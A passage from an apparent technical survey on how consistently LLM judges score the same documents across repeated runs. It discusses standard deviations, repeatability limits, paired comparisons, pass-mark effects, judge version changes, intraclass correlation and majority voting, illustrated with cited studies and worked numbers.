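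*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found less agreement when the judge had to choose among ordered levels. GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at temperature 1, twice judged 82 pairs of a text and a criterion, and gave the same verdict both times on 71. The study also tested two models that return probabilities instead of writing text. One, Perplexity's Decider, returned identical probabilities when the researchers repeated its requests minutes later. The other, Jev, judged a set of chemistry answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of pairs.

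*Into the Unknown* has the most recent judges and the most demanding task. AI agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, and each judge had to examine a submission's paper, code and logs. A submission must pass three tests: integrity (no fabricated or unverifiable claims), completeness (all the required files and records) and sufficiency (results that meet the standard a scientist set). It passes a test only if it passes every rubric item in it. The table gives the share of cases in which all four runs agreed.

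| What the four runs agreed on | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-Opus-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of a submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether it passed on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it passed on integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it passed all three tests | 100% | 98.1% |
| Rating of one item on the scientific rubric | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating of one item on the integrity rubric | 87.6% | 92.7% |

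The two scores of 100% are weaker evidence than the first two rows, where the outcomes varied between submissions. GPT-6-Astra never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, so its verdicts at that level and the next were always "no", and a judge that rejected everything without reading it would also score 100%.

Across repeated runs, Claude-Opus-5.5 gave individual items the same rating more often than GPT-6-Astra did, but it gave the same overall grade much less often. The overall grade requires every item to pass, so if one failing rating changes to a pass, a submission that failed six items still fails, while one that failed only that item now passes. *Into the Unknown* infers that Claude's changes fell more often on items that decided the grade. Agreement on individual items is therefore a poor guide to agreement on this kind of grade.

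### The measurements side by side

The table converts an SD or range to a share of the scale's length where possible. Percentages of identical results have no such conversion.

| Study | Judge | Scale | Items and runs | Result | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 1 to 10 | 58 answers, 50 runs | SD 0.60 | 6.7% |
| *MÖVE* | Repeated runs of one judge | 0 to 1 | 10 runs | Average SD 0.043 to 0.054 | 4.3 to 5.4% |
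| *PolicyLLM* | Two or three from a pool of four | 0 to 5 | 10 answers, 3 runs | Pooled SD 0.19; largest range 0.5 | 3.9%; 10% |
| Lau | Gemini 2.5 Flash, temperature 1 | 0 to 1 | 10 runs | Range of 1 on the worst answers | 100% |
| Hajizada and colleagues | gpt-4.1; gpt-5; gpt-5-mini | Homework total | 23 students, 5 runs | Largest range 1.0; 5.0; 6.5 | Total marks not stated |
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 to 1 | 9,045 answers from each of 3 models, 5 runs | 86.3 to 89.9% identical; averages within 0.0017 | 0.17% for the averages |
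| *Into the Unknown* | GPT-6-Astra; Claude-Opus-5.5 | Overall grade | 52 submissions, 4 runs | 86.5%; 57.7% identical | – |
| Biskupski and Kleber | 12 models, 3 prompts each | Two labels | 534 examples, 5 runs | At least 95.54% agreement | – |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordered levels | 82 pairs, 2 runs | 86.6% identical | – |

The estimate of 4 to 7% comes from the first three rows. Yang and colleagues applied a limit to their judge's coefficient of variation, and that limit, 5%, falls within the same range. For a survey with a score of 8.2, it allows an SD of 4.6% of the scale's length.

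The estimate is a reasonable starting point for planning a check, but it doesn't replace the check. It comes from only three studies, whose judges include GPT-4o-mini and other models that are now old. Of the studies in the table, only *Into the Unknown* tested GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5, and it recorded whether their verdicts agreed but not how much their scores varied.

### Why the results seem to disagree

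One study found 95% agreement, while another found identical totals for 13% of students. Much of this gap would remain even if both studies had used the same judge, because they used it for different tasks.

How often two runs of the same judge agree on the same document depends on the scale. The flood summary has a 5% chance of scoring 6, a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 35% chance of scoring 8, so two runs give it the same score 48.5% of the time. Suppose a company records only whether the summary passes. Two runs always agree if the pass mark is 6, but they agree 90.5% of the time if it is 7 and only 54.5% if it is 8. A yes-or-no verdict hides most of the variation when the document is well clear of the pass mark, and much less when it is close.

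Researchers also choose documents for different purposes. Biskupski and Kleber assembled examples that a human annotator could give one of two labels, and many of them were probably easy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used answers of nearly equal quality as a stress test, and Tamba's experiment on temperature 0 used only items near the pass mark. High agreement on examples like Biskupski and Kleber's is weak evidence of high agreement on close cases like those in the other two studies.

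A total made from many marks rarely repeats exactly, even when each mark is stable. In Hajizada and colleagues' study, where the homework had 26 questions, gpt-5 gave 13% of students the same total in all five runs, and gpt-4.1 did so for 65%. If the marks changed independently and never cancelled out, gpt-5 would have repeated 92.5% of its marks in all five runs and gpt-4.1 would have repeated 98.4%. The two models may therefore differ less on a single question than their totals suggest.

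Averaging over many documents can hide run-to-run variation. In *ListQA* and *Behind Aggregate Scores*, many individual results changed between runs but the averages hardly moved. The largest range in a sample, such as the 6.5 points for gpt-5-mini, describes only the least stable document.

The percentage of items with identical results across runs depends on the number of runs. Luna's 86.6% comes from two runs and GPT-6-Astra's 86.5% from four, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If all of Luna's items were equally likely to change, its figure would fall to about 74% over four runs.

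### Patterns that recur and patterns that don't

The most consistent finding is that a minority of documents produce most of the variation. It appears in Lau's chatbot answers, in the 50-run data from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, in *ListQA*, and in Jev's verdicts, although these studies used different judges and scales. The cause of this instability is less clear. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, verdicts changed more often on coding, writing and reasoning than on factual knowledge and role-play, but each type had only two or three questions and the differences were not statistically significant for either judge. Lau found that completeness scores varied more than accuracy or relevance scores, but the data came from a single company's chatbot.

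Temperature 0 usually reduces the spread without removing it. Apart from Lau's GPT models and Tamba's experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its pairwise comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The share of runs that differed from the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, half of GPT-4.1-mini's runs still differed from the majority verdict.

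Only Lau provides evidence that Claude models hardly benefit from temperature 0. Ayyagari's results complicate this finding. In those tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always repeated its verdicts on one benchmark at temperature 0, although cached replies may partly explain this. The same model's scores varied noticeably when Lau asked it to rate completeness from 0 to 1. The difference may be due more to the task than to the model.

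Several studies also found that changing the judge affects results more than rerunning the same judge. In *MÖVE*, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, a gap larger than the average SD of repeated runs. The majority verdicts of the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* differed on 7 of the 29 questions. In Lau's study, both Claude models scored one answer close to 0 for relevance and accuracy, while most of the other judges scored it highly. The Claude models gave low scores because the answer described business tools, and they interpreted the question as asking what the assistant itself could do.

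A larger judge may give better grades, but it is not consistently steadier than a smaller one. Biskupski and Kleber found that small models such as Gemma 2 9B repeated their verdicts more often than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In the homework study, the full gpt-4.1 was steadier than its mini version, while gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini repeated their totals exactly for the same number of students.

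## What the spread means for comparing systems

An SD of 0.3 points in a judge's scores for one document may be small enough for comparing two systems or far too large, depending mostly on how many documents there are, how much they differ, and whether both systems wrote theirs for the same prompts.

### Two single scores

Suppose that two documents have the same long-run mean under a judge, and that the judge grades each of them once. Each score has a variance of s², where s is the judge's SD. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the scores has a variance of 2s² and an SD of √2 × s. A normally distributed difference stays within 1.96 of its SDs 95% of the time, which puts the limit at

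1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s

If a judge's repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.3, two single scores will differ by more than 0.83 points because of run-to-run variation alone only 5% of the time. A gap of 0.5 between two documents is therefore unremarkable, but a gap of 1.2 is good evidence that this judge would rate one of them higher on average.

Medical researchers use the same limit to describe their instruments, and *Robotic tests for position sense and movement discrimination in the upper limb* calls it the repeatability coefficient. *Speckle tracking echocardiography in mature Irish Wolfhound dogs* notes that the limit assumes the same SD for large and small measurements, and checks this with a graph and a rank correlation. That assumption often fails for judges' scores. If two documents come from groups with different pooled SDs, s₁ and s₂, the limit is 1.96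 × √(s₁² + s₂²).

The limit is also unreliable for whole-number scores with a small spread. If a judge gives a document one grade 90% of the time and the next grade 10% of the time, the SD is 0.3 and the limit is 0.83, yet two runs differ by a full point 18% of the time. The limit works better for the flood summary, which has a true SD of 0.557. Its limit is 1.54, and two runs differ by two points in 3.5% of cases. For whole-number scores, the share of pairs of runs that agree within a tolerance is a safer guide.

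Averaging k runs for each score divides s by √k, so five runs would lower the limit from 0.83 to 0.37. Averaging over many documents also reduces the effect of judge spread, but then the differences between the documents matter too.

### The average over many documents

Suppose that a system has written D documents and the judge grades each of them k times. The variance of the system's average score is

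σ²/D + s²/(Dk)

Here σ is the SD of the documents' long-run means. The first term arises because the prompts are a sample of those the system could face, and another sample might have been easier or harder. The number of runs appears only in the second term. The table uses invented values of σ = 0.6 and s = 0.3.

| Documents | Runs on each | Total gradings | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
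| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.134 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 0.123 |
| 25 | Endless | – | 0.120 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.095 |

Grading 50 documents once gives a more precise average than grading 25 documents any number of times. The standard deviation of scores between documents is twice that between the judge's runs on the same document, so run-to-run variation accounts for only a fifth of the variance even when each document is graded once.

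More documents cost more than more gradings, however. If a new document costs c times as much as one grading, going from k to k + 1 runs is the better use of a fixed budget when

c > k(k + 1) × σ²/s²

In this example σ²/s² is 4, so a second run is worthwhile when a document costs more than eight gradings, and a third when it costs more than 24. A short chat reply rarely costs that much, but a research report that takes an AI agent hours to write may well, as may a prompt that needs an expert to write its rubric. With a very noisy judge, for which s was 1.2, twice σ, a second run would be worthwhile even for documents that cost half as much as a grading.

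Extra runs are also the only option when a benchmark has no more prompts. But they can't reduce the standard error below σ/√D, which in the example is 11% below the value for a single run.

### Comparing systems on the same prompts

Most benchmarks give every system the same prompts, which makes comparisons much more precise. In the variance decomposition that Stanford AIMS Lab presents, each prompt has a difficulty that affects every system, plus an interaction that makes a particular system unusually good or bad on it. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes the shared difficulty but leaves the interaction and the judge's deviations.

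The analysis should therefore start with the difference between the two systems' scores on each prompt. Suppose two systems answer eight prompts and the judge grades every answer twice. The scores below are averages of the two runs.

| Prompt | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
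| 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |

The differences average 0.375 and have an SD of 0.518, so the standard error is 0.518/√8 = 0.183. With eight differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 (from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom). The interval for the gap is

0.375 ± 2.36 × 0.183, or −0.06 to 0.81

System A is probably better, but these eight prompts don't quite establish it. Ignoring the pairing and comparing the scores as two separate groups of eight would give an interval from −0.98 to 1.73, about three times as wide as the paired interval. Most of that width would come from prompts 4 and 7 being hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty is irrelevant to which system is better.

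The paired interval already includes judge spread, because each difference contains the run-to-run deviations in the scores it is computed from. Adding a separate allowance for the judge would count that spread twice.

Pairing also makes extra runs more useful. If the judge's SD is 0.3, it contributes 0.09 to the variance of each difference in the table. That is a third of the paired variance of 0.268, but under 3% of the 3.20 in the unpaired calculation. Unlimited runs would narrow the paired interval from ±0.43 to about ±0.35, while doubling the prompts to 16 would narrow it to about ±0.28. For a paired comparison, the cost rule above should use the variance of the differences in long-run means in place of σ², and 2s² in place of s².

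### Error bars that are too short

A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as if they were new documents. Five runs on each of 25 documents produce 125 scores, and statistics software given all of them will divide their SD by √125. With σ = 0.6 and s = 0.3, that gives a standard error of 0.060 instead of the correct 0.123. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the system's true average only about 66% of the time. Averaging the runs on each document first, then calculating the standard error from the 25 averages, avoids this mistake.

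The opposite shortcut is to grade the whole set five times, calculate the system's average each time and use the SD of the five averages as an error bar. In the example, this SD would be about 0.3/√25 = 0.06. It describes how much the average would move if someone regraded the same documents, but it leaves out the variation from the choice of prompts, so it can't show whether the system would still be ahead on new ones. Dividing by √5, to describe the average of all five gradings, would shrink the error bar to 0.027, less than a quarter of the full standard error.

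Both kinds of error bar look the same on a chart, so a caption should specify what varied between the repetitions.

### Judge spread in two published rankings

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, reports the spread from the judge separately from the spread due to item sampling. It measures judge spread by having GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 wide for factual correctness, 0.011 for topic match, 0.014 for faithfulness and 0.021 for noise sensitivity.

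Judging by the SDs, these intervals are probably for the average of one run rather than of all ten, though the paper doesn't make this clear. For faithfulness, the average SD on a single item was 0.043. If the errors on different items were independent, the interval for one run's average over 200 items would be about 0.012 wide, and the interval for the ten-run average would be about 0.004 wide. The published width of 0.014 is much closer to the one-run figure. The one-run interval is also more useful, because a leaderboard normally relies on one grading.

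*MÖVE* notes that the intervals are about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models. In summarisation, its 39 models score from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbours are on average 0.008 apart. The paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers, and its separate analysis of item sampling supports this. In question answering, only 2 of the 38 neighbouring pairs had intervals that didn't overlap, and the top model's interval overlapped those of 15 others.

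These tiers are probably larger than they need to be. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a direct test of the difference between two independent averages needs only 2.77. All the models answered the same items, so a paired test could separate some of them at even smaller gaps.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can predict where AI research is heading from papers published before a cut-off date. The researchers graded the same 500 answers, from five methods on 100 tasks, five times for factuality and for alignment with what later happened. They then averaged each score by method within each of four types of task, which gave 20 averages of about 25 answers each. Across the five gradings, the most that any average varied was 0.053 for factuality and 0.014 for alignment.

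Those ranges matter because the methods' scores were close. In the main results, the best method led the second by 0.02 or less in 12 of the 16 combinations of base model and task type, for both scores. Judge spread should be smaller in the main results because they average 125 answers per method. The largest SD among the 20 factuality averages was 0.021. If errors are independent, averaging five times as many answers reduces this to 0.0094, and the 2.77 rule gives a limit of 0.026. In that worst case, regrading alone could produce most of the factuality leads. The equivalent limit for alignment is 0.007, so many of the alignment leads would probably remain after regrading, though perhaps not with a new set of tasks.

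Errors in the alignment scores may also not be independent across answers. Single answers had an average SD of 0.004, so averaging 25 of them with equal, independent errors should have reduced it to 0.0008. The least stable 25-answer average had an SD of 0.006. Either a few of its answers' scores changed a great deal between passes, or many changed together. If many changed together, an average of 125 answers might be no steadier than an average of 25.

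### Rankings of near-ties

A ranking can look chaotic even when the scores behind it hardly move. The clearest example is in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang wanted to study whether a model can tell from a half-finished solution whether its answer will be correct, and they fixed their criteria for a stable judge before collecting the data. Their judges failed those criteria in both campaigns, so the study never began. The audit covers 52,988 request attempts, but its two main figures come from far smaller samples.

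In the first campaign, another model wrote four candidate solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge read between a quarter and all of a solution and gave the probability that its final answer was correct. It answered every question twice, with the meanings of the two answer labels swapped the second time, to cancel any preference for a label. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and compared how the original and repeated scores ranked the four candidates. In the 31 usable groups, the median rank correlation was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

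With four candidates and no ties, a correlation of 0.40 can mean that the first candidate fell to third place. Even one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.80, which is below the requirement. The median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, but the candidates were too close to rank. In about 84% of the problems, all four were right or all four were wrong, and the median smallest gap between two neighbours was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

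More runs wouldn't have made the ranking reliable. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that drew up to 500 samples for each measurement, or 748,000 calls in total, and it met the 0.90 requirement in none of 500 simulations. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't help rank candidates that are equally good.

In the second campaign, a judge put ten items in order. When the researchers repeated 100 requests unchanged at least a day later, 78 returned exactly the same order, short of the required 99. This 0.78 is a share of exact matches, so it can't be compared with the correlation of 0.40. The same replies look much steadier by other measures. The top item stayed the same in 95 of the 100, and 98.6% of all pairs of items kept their order. A follow-up found no visible effect from waiting a day. Median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days.

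The right measure depends on the decision. A company that will buy only the best system needs to know how often the top-ranked system changes between runs, not how often seventh and eighth place swap. A table that shows the whole ranking should also give the gaps between scores and their intervals. Otherwise, readers will assume that systems 0.001 points apart differ as much as systems a full point apart.

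### New answers from the same systems

The σ in the formula for a system's average includes the regeneration spread, so an error bar calculated across documents also includes it, but one calculated from repeated gradings doesn't.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, show how much run-to-run variation can change results. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions and had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline. A program checked the quotations, and a judge, deepseek-v4-flash, decided whether they fully supported the claims. The final score is the percentage of claims that passed every check. The researchers ran the whole process three times with the same questions. The table shows results for some of the models.

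| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 78.3 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 75.6 | 81.3 | 78.5 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 73.5 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 72.0 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 66.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 60.3 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 43.2 |

The ranking was mostly stable across rounds. gpt-5-mini came first in every round, and claude-opus-5 stayed far behind the leaders. But gemini-3.8-flash beat deepseek-v4-pro and gemini-3.6-flash beat gpt-5.4-mini only in the first round, and both lost those comparisons in the next two. The paper's main analysis uses only the first round.

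The pooled SD between rounds is 2.6 points across all 14 models. By the 2.77 rule, two single-round scores must differ by about 7.3 points before this variation is unlikely to explain the gap. The SD includes the combined variation from regenerating and regrading the answers, but not variation from the choice of questions.

### Shifts that affect every document

Twelve of the 14 models in that study scored higher in round 3 than in round 1. If each model's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of at least 12 moving in the same direction would have been only 1.3%. The average score across all models was 49.1% in round 1, 51.8% in round 2 and 51.7% in round 3. This may be because something common to all the models, such as the judge's behaviour, changed after round 1, but the published results can't confirm this.

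A shift of this kind is harder to deal with than ordinary judge spread because it doesn't average away. Suppose that every score in a grading session rises or falls by the same random amount, with an SD of h. If R independent sessions each grade every document k times, the variance of a system's average is

σ²/D + s²/(DkR) + h²/R

The last term doesn't contain D or k. With σ = 0.6, s = 0.3, h = 0.1 and a single session of one run, the standard error is 0.167 for 25 documents and 0.101 for 2,500. Calculating it from the differences between documents would give 0.134 and 0.013, and the nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value 88% of the time with 25 documents and only 21% of the time with 2,500. Adding documents narrows the interval but doesn't correct the shift in the average at its centre.

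A session's shift cancels out of the gap between two systems' scores if the judge grades both systems in that session and the shift affects them equally. When a leaderboard adds a system months later, the two sessions' shifts don't cancel, and they would add noise with an SD of √2 × 0.1 = 0.14 points to the gap, however many documents each system wrote.

### Prompt wording and settings

A fixed prompt can have the same effect as a shared shift, because another sensible wording might have raised or lowered most of the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* finds in simulations that intervals that ignore the choice of prompt, judge and temperature become less reliable as the number of items grows. In its safety-classification data, these intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted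 for those choices. For ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%.

The safety experiment also measured how much each grading choice contributed to the variance. Three judges classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions of each combination. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Using three wordings and three judges without repetitions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grading per answer. The full design would reduce it by only about another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

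These proportions are specific to that task. Most of the answers were clearly safe, so a change of wording could make little difference. The paper also treats its estimate for wording as a lower bound.

The prompt given to the systems under test can also affect a comparison, sometimes more than the judge's prompt does. Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction, from asking for a short quotation to asking for one that supports every point of the claim. gpt-5.4-mini gained 18.3 points and gemini-3.6-flash gained 1.1, although the two had been only 6.5 points apart in the first round. The weakest model, gpt-4.1-mini, lost 4.8. Part of each change is ordinary variation between rounds, but that variation is much too small to explain the 17-point difference between the first two models' gains.

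### A different judge

Replacing the judge can change the gaps between systems as well as their scores. In the same clinical study, deepseek-v4-flash found full support for 73.8% of the claims it checked from deepseek-v4-pro and for 73.5% of those from gemini-3.8-flash. When grok-4.3 judged the same claims and quotations, the figures were 62.6% and 53.6%, so deepseek-v4-pro's lead grew from 0.3 points to 9. Favouritism by deepseek-v4-flash towards a model from the same company can't explain this change, since the larger lead appeared under grok-4.3, a judge from another company.

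A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges of increasing size from the Qwen3 family and successive releases of MiniMax M2, using the same responses from four datasets with human labels. In paired tests corrected for 18 comparisons, only two comparisons showed a significant gain, both from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one. None of the MiniMax updates did. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets.

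They also tested majority voting across repeated runs of one judge. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Errors in repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax ones, so a judge that was wrong once was usually wrong again.

Two equally accurate judges can still disagree about individual documents, and accuracy figures don't show this. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new version of Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although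 it wrote specific comments on each one.

Subtracting a constant from every score would roughly correct Qwen's average, but it can't work for Gemma, because the scores of weak and strong proposals moved in opposite directions. The new Mistral has hardly any differences left to correct.

### Pass marks

Some comparisons use the number of documents that pass rather than the average score. The table shows how quickly the risk of a changed verdict falls with distance from the pass mark, assuming normally distributed scores and a judge with an SD of 0.3.

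| Distance of the long-run mean from the pass mark | Chance that two runs give different verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4% |

The share of verdicts that change between two gradings depends on where the pass mark lies. If the documents' long-run mean scores have an SD of 0.6 and the pass mark is at their average, about 20% of verdicts will change. If the pass mark is 1.2 points below the average, only about 4% will, even though the judge's scores vary just as much from run to run.

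Verdicts that change from fail to pass partly offset those that change from pass to fail, but if 20 of 100 verdicts changed, the pass rate would still typically move by four or five percentage points. A five-point lead between two systems could therefore come from regrading alone, even if their average scores varied much less.

Judge spread also biases the pass rate. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 points below the average in this example. Without judge spread, 84% of the documents would pass. With one run each, only 81% do, because more documents lie just above the mark than just below it, so more drop below it than rise above it. Averaging several runs before applying the pass mark moves the rate towards 84%. Two systems should therefore have the same number of runs per document, or the one with more runs may gain an advantage unrelated to its answers.

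In real data, disagreement is also concentrated in borderline cases. In the safety experiment with 141 answers, nearly all the disagreement between judges came from the roughly 6% of answers where it was debatable whether the system had refused properly.

A rule such as "keep the top 30%" also sets a pass mark, but its position depends on the other documents. When Zhang and Yang replaced their judges, the selected 30% changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this would have happened with the same judges, because they ran at a temperature of 0.6. Compared with a second grading by the same versions, the replacement added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, leaving about 25, 4 and 45 points from ordinary regrading. Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral therefore came from run-to-run variation among closely ranked proposals, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the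 new version.

GPT-5.5 was a stricter judge than GPT-5.4. On 48 proposals chosen for testing judges, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of a fixed cutoff in 12.5% of cases. On a larger and more ordinary set, this happened in 33% of cases. Adjusting GPT-5.5's scores to match GPT-5.4's scale reduced this to 19%.

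## Reducing the spread without making the judge worse

A judge that gives every document the same grade has an SD, range and CV of zero, so it would pass any limit on those figures, but its scores would be worthless. Judges using published rubrics can come close to this. AutoSurvey, an early system for writing surveys of scientific literature, introduced a rubric that grades coverage, structure and relevance from 1 to 5, and many later projects adopted it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the AutoSurvey evaluation with its original prompts and criteria, AutoSurvey and their own system, DeepSurvey, both scored 5 out of 5 on everything.

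The rubric once separated good surveys from bad ones. In AutoSurvey's own validation, its rank correlation with human judgments reached 0.54. Yang and colleagues think language models have since improved so much that every recent system meets the rubric's basic standards. Under their replacement rubric, the same two systems scored 7.96 and 8.34 out of 10. They changed the criteria and the scale together, so it isn't clear which change restored the difference.

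Recent judges can also give scores that cluster near the top of a scale. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), four judges rated 18 simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 5, in tests from the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of overall quality averaged 4.88, while a panel of counselling experts averaged about 2.95. An average so close to the maximum leaves little room for scores to vary between runs or to distinguish a good session from an excellent one.

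### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) catches this problem because it compares the variation between runs with the variation between documents:

ICC = σ² / (σ² + s²)

σ is the SD of the documents' long-run means, and s is the judge's SD on one document. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which uses the ICC to check human experts, describes it as the share of score variance due to systematic differences among the items. We can estimate the ICC from a repeated-grading check with k runs per document. The average of the documents' run variances gives s². The variance of the documents' average scores, minus the part that comes from the runs, s²/k, gives σ².

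The table compares two invented judges that grade the same documents with the same SD.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| SD between runs on one document | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SD of the documents' long-run means | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| ICC | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Chance that single runs put two random documents in the order of their long-run means | 92% | 69% |

Judge B gives nearly all documents the same grade, so its ordering of two documents is not much better than chance. A stability check that reported only the SD would miss this and rate these judges as equal. If a judge always gives the same grade, the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined. Some software may report this as an error or a blank, and either is a reason to look at the scores.

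A high ICC doesn't prove that a judge's scores measure quality. Each document's long-run mean comes from the judge's own scores, so a judge that graded purely by word count could have an ICC of 1. The ICC also depends on the sample, since a set of very similar documents lowers it for any judge. The usual verbal labels for ICC values don't help much, because an ICC of 0.70 is "good" in Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines but "moderate" in Koo and Li's 2016 guidelines.

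### Averaging several runs

Averaging k independent runs divides the judge's SD by √k and leaves the documents' long-run means unchanged. Replacing s² with s²/k in the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the ICC of the average from the ICC of one run, R:

ICC of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide a real example. They asked language models to plan an asteroid-mining campaign, a problem from an international competition in spacecraft trajectory design. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the plans against 26 true-or-false criteria, with one point for each. To test its consistency, they had it grade 20 of GPT-5's plans five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for one run, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.937 for the average of five, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97.

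The formula gives 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937, and it also reproduces both ends of the second interval. The higher figure is therefore not additional evidence that the judge is consistent, because it follows from the lower one. Papers often label the lower figure ICC(2,1) and the higher one ICC(2,k). A paper that reports "an ICC of 0.94" without specifying which could be describing a very steady judge or the average of five runs of a fairly noisy one.

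| Runs averaged | SD relative to one run | ICC, starting from 0.748 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Averaging k runs takes k times as many judge calls, and each extra run helps less than the one before. Judge B would need 21 runs per document to reach an ICC of 0.90, so improving the rubric would be a better use of effort. For their main results, del Campo and colleagues graded 100 plans per model once each, which is sensible because more documents usually improve an average more than extra runs do. The ICC of 0.748 may understate how well the judge separates plans in the main study, because all 20 test plans came from one model, whereas the models' averages in the full comparison ranged from 5.5 to 21.2 points.

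Averaging should also make a noisy judge's scores agree better with human marks. Random variation between runs multiplies the judge's correlation with those marks by √ICC. If judge B's long-run means had a correlation of 0.60 with human marks, the correlation would be 0.33 for single runs and 0.50 for five-run averages. For judge A, averaging five runs would only raise the correlation from 0.58 to 0.60.

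Repeated verdicts need to be combined by majority vote instead of averaged. *The Coin Flip Judge?* drew random subsets from its 50 runs per question and found that the majority vote of 11 runs matched that of all 50 with 95% probability on average. High-variance questions needed 15 runs. The hardest questions need many more than these averages suggest. On one question, the judge gave the less common verdict in 46% of runs. At that rate, the majority vote of 11 runs matches the long-run majority only about 61% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 420 runs, so it would make more sense to record a tie.

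### Majority votes and switching off sampling

In *Rating Roulette*, Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier tested whether votes make a judge more accurate, and whether turning off random sampling does just as well. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is between runs on the same document, and the expected disagreement is between labels drawn at random from all the documents. Suppose a judge labels 90% of summaries as accurate in each run, and two runs agree on 90% of the summaries. Two random labels would differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. If the judge used both labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.80. At a given rate of agreement, alpha is therefore lower for a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict,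 as is the ICC. For numerical scores, alpha based on squared differences is almost identical to the ICC, because the observed disagreement is 2s² and the expected disagreement is 2(σ² + s²).

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a set of 5,212 news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, they compared 761 pairs of chatbot conversations that at least two people had also judged, and chose the better conversation in each pair or declared a tie.

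| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
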